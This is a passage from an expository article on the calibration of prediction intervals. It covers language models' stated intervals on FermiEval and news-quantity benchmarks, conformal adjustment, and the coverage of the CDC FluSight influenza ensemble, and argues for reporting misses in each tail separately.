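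To allow for autocorrelation, they used a value of 0.19, the average estimate from the individual series. Choosing a value to match the forecast errors would have given about 0.4, but the lower value kept the check more independent of the errors it was testing. They then plotted the PIT values with bands from surrogate data and found the PIT values compatible with the model.

They also simulated 200 technologies over 50 years from a correct model. With five training changes, the PIT values were visibly non-uniform. Most of the non-uniformity disappeared when they used the true variance instead of an estimate. The rest disappeared when they also simulated a separate seven-year series for each forecast, so that no two forecasts shared data. Anyone who compared the real tail counts with exactly 10% could therefore have blamed the experience curve for an error in the Student t approximation.

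### Intervals stated by language models

Researchers can get intervals from a language model without assuming a distributional family. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles.

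Coverage of the 90% intervals ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.6%. If the questions are independent, the 95% Wilson interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage runs from 76.5% to 81.5%, so its shortfall from 90% is not due to chance. In a separate comparison of 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, three models had coverage below the nominal level at every level, and the shortfall was larger at the higher levels.

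Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models are overconfident, but they do not report how many answers fell above the intervals and how many below. The best model missed about 209 answers, against 100 expected. If its errors are normal on some scale, either of these faults would produce that total:

| Fault | Misses on one side | Misses on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Correct centre, but the true standard deviation is 1.31 times the one implied | 105 | 105 |
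| Correct width, but every interval is 0.81 standard deviations too low or every one too high | 202 | 7 |

The first fault would be fixed by widening the intervals and the second by moving them. Even a three-bin table could not fully separate the two faults, because intervals shifted up on some questions and down on others would produce counts like those in the first row.

The instructions specified a 90% interval but not that 5% should lie on each side, so unequal tail counts might partly reflect the choice of endpoints. But the models also gave a median for each question. If a model is calibrated, the true answer should fall above its median about half the time, regardless of the endpoints, so counting how often this happens would be a simple test of whether its predictions are systematically too high or too low.

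Coverage also fell as the true answers grew. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Grouping by outcome can make even correct forecasts look wrong, as in the earlier example of drives over 40 minutes. This effect probably explains only part of the decline, because the answers span so many orders of magnitude. Grouping questions by the model's stated median would avoid the effect.

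Grouping by the number of searches is safer because the model finishes searching before anyone knows the answer. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five. The models probably searched longer on harder questions without widening their intervals enough.

### FermiEval and its conformal adjustment

Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They fitted corrections on 500 questions and tested them on another 500. The models were all small and inexpensive, and they gave each interval as two whole-number powers of ten. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, including intervals the researchers built from the probabilities it gave to each power of ten.

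| Requested coverage | Stated intervals | Intervals from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Requesting higher coverage barely changed how often the stated intervals contained the answer. Whole-number answers cannot explain the shortfall, because an answer equal to an endpoint counts as inside, so a correct 99% interval would contain the answer at least 99% of the time.

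Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model bases each interval on a random slice of its full distribution. If the slice contains a share β of the probability, a 99% interval covers 0.99β, and coverage cannot exceed β at any requested level. Coverage of 65% for a 99% interval would imply a β of about 0.66. Epstein and colleagues do not test the hypothesis against the tails. If the full distribution is right and the slice is equally likely to lie anywhere in it, 65% coverage should leave about 17.5% of answers on each side of the interval. A large imbalance would be evidence against the hypothesis.

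Their main correction is a conformal adjustment. For an interval from L to U and a true answer y, all written as powers of ten, they compute the score

s = max(L − y, y − U).

The score is positive if the answer lies outside the interval and negative if it lies strictly inside. For 99% coverage, the method sorts the 500 scores from the training questions in ascending order and takes the 496th (0.99 × 501, rounded up) as q. It then replaces each new interval from L to U with one from L − q to U + q. This brought coverage on the test questions close to 99%. It also lowered an interval score that penalises both width and misses by 59% on average at this level, because the original intervals were so narrow that having fewer misses outweighed the extra width.

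The adjustment guarantees total coverage, averaged over training sets, but not an equal share of misses at each end. It adds the same q at both ends, so if a model's estimates are usually too low, nearly all the remaining misses can lie above the intervals. A forecaster could instead calibrate each end separately to leave 0.5% of answers beyond it. But while the combined adjustment uses the fifth-largest of 500 scores, each separate adjustment would use the second-largest, so one or two unusual questions could change the result.

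### Later results for language models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that 95% intervals covered between 9% and 44% of answers, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. This is far lower than the coverage of the 90% intervals in QuantSightBench, which suggests that coverage depends heavily on the questions and instructions as well as the model. Conformal adjustment again brought most results close to the target.

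*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that extra reasoning had no significant effect on coverage. In QuantSightBench, it raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% but did not consistently help GPT-5.1.

*CausalDS* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task, which was to estimate from data how much a treatment changes an outcome and give a 95% interval. Coverage was below 95% for every model on both of its exams, and GPT-6 Astra's was 46%. One exam had only seven such tasks per run. A calibrated model would miss at least one of seven 30% of the time, so a small shortfall there means little. The other exam had 34, enough to show that coverage near 46% is not due to chance.

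*CausalDS* also divides the misses by cause. On clean data, coverage was 79%, and all 15 misses came from intervals that were centred well enough but too narrow. Under the worst measurement problems, coverage fell to 29%, and 39% of the misses came from a shifted estimate. This breakdown is more informative than total coverage, but it does not show whether the shifted estimates were too high or too low.

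### Influenza forecasts

Since 2013, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a forecasting project called FluSight. About 30 teams now forecast hospital admissions for the current week and the next three, for the whole country and for each state. They submit their forecasts as quantiles, and the official combined forecast, or ensemble, takes the median of the teams' values at each quantile level. Frutos and colleagues measured its coverage over three seasons:

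| Season | National, 50% intervals | National, 95% intervals | States and territories, 50% intervals | States and territories, 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

In 2024–25, the 50% intervals covered too many outcomes and the 95% intervals too few. The earlier normal forecasts of heavy-tailed outcomes had the same pattern. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports a milder version in one model's COVID-19 forecasts for US states, with slightly too much coverage for intervals from 10% to 70% and too little from 80% upward. Mixing quiet and turbulent weeks could cause this pattern, because an interval of typical width is too wide in most weeks and much too narrow in a few.

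The national coverage of 80.8% in 2022–23 corresponds to 42 of 52 forecasts. If the forecasts were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 68% to 89%, well below the nominal 95%. But a sudden surge in admissions can make all four forecasts issued in the same week miss. If those four together provide only as much information as one, the effective sample size is 13 and the interval runs from 54% to 94%. Dependence between weeks would widen it further, so one season of national forecasts is weak evidence that the prediction intervals are too narrow.

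Adding the states gives thousands of forecasts, but these also tend to miss in the same weeks. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) calculated weekly coverage across the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. In 2022–23, the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals covered every outcome in their best week but only 29% in their worst, when they missed in about 37 of the 52 places. Coverage over the whole season was 85.8% one week ahead and 77.9% four weeks ahead.

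Frutos and colleagues also tried six ensembles that gave more weight to teams with good recent forecasts. For state forecasts, all six had 95% coverage closer to the target than the official ensemble did in every season. But the one with the best overall score for national forecasts changed each season.

A table counting the outcomes below, inside and above the 95% interval would show which way the forecasts missed. The teams' 2021–23 submissions included the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles among 23 levels, so the table needs no further modelling, only counting. If the ten national misses of 2022–23 split nine to one between the tails, a two-sided test comparing the tails would give a p-value of 0.02, before any adjustment for dependence.

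Even an equal number of misses in each tail could hide a bias that changes direction. Mathis and colleagues report that most ensembles predict too few admissions when the numbers are rising steeply and too many when they are falling steeply. Over a whole season, these errors produce misses in both tails and make the forecasts look too narrow, although part of the problem is that they follow the trend too slowly. Separate tables for rising and falling weeks would reveal this if the analyst classifies the weeks by the trend in the data available when the teams made their forecasts.
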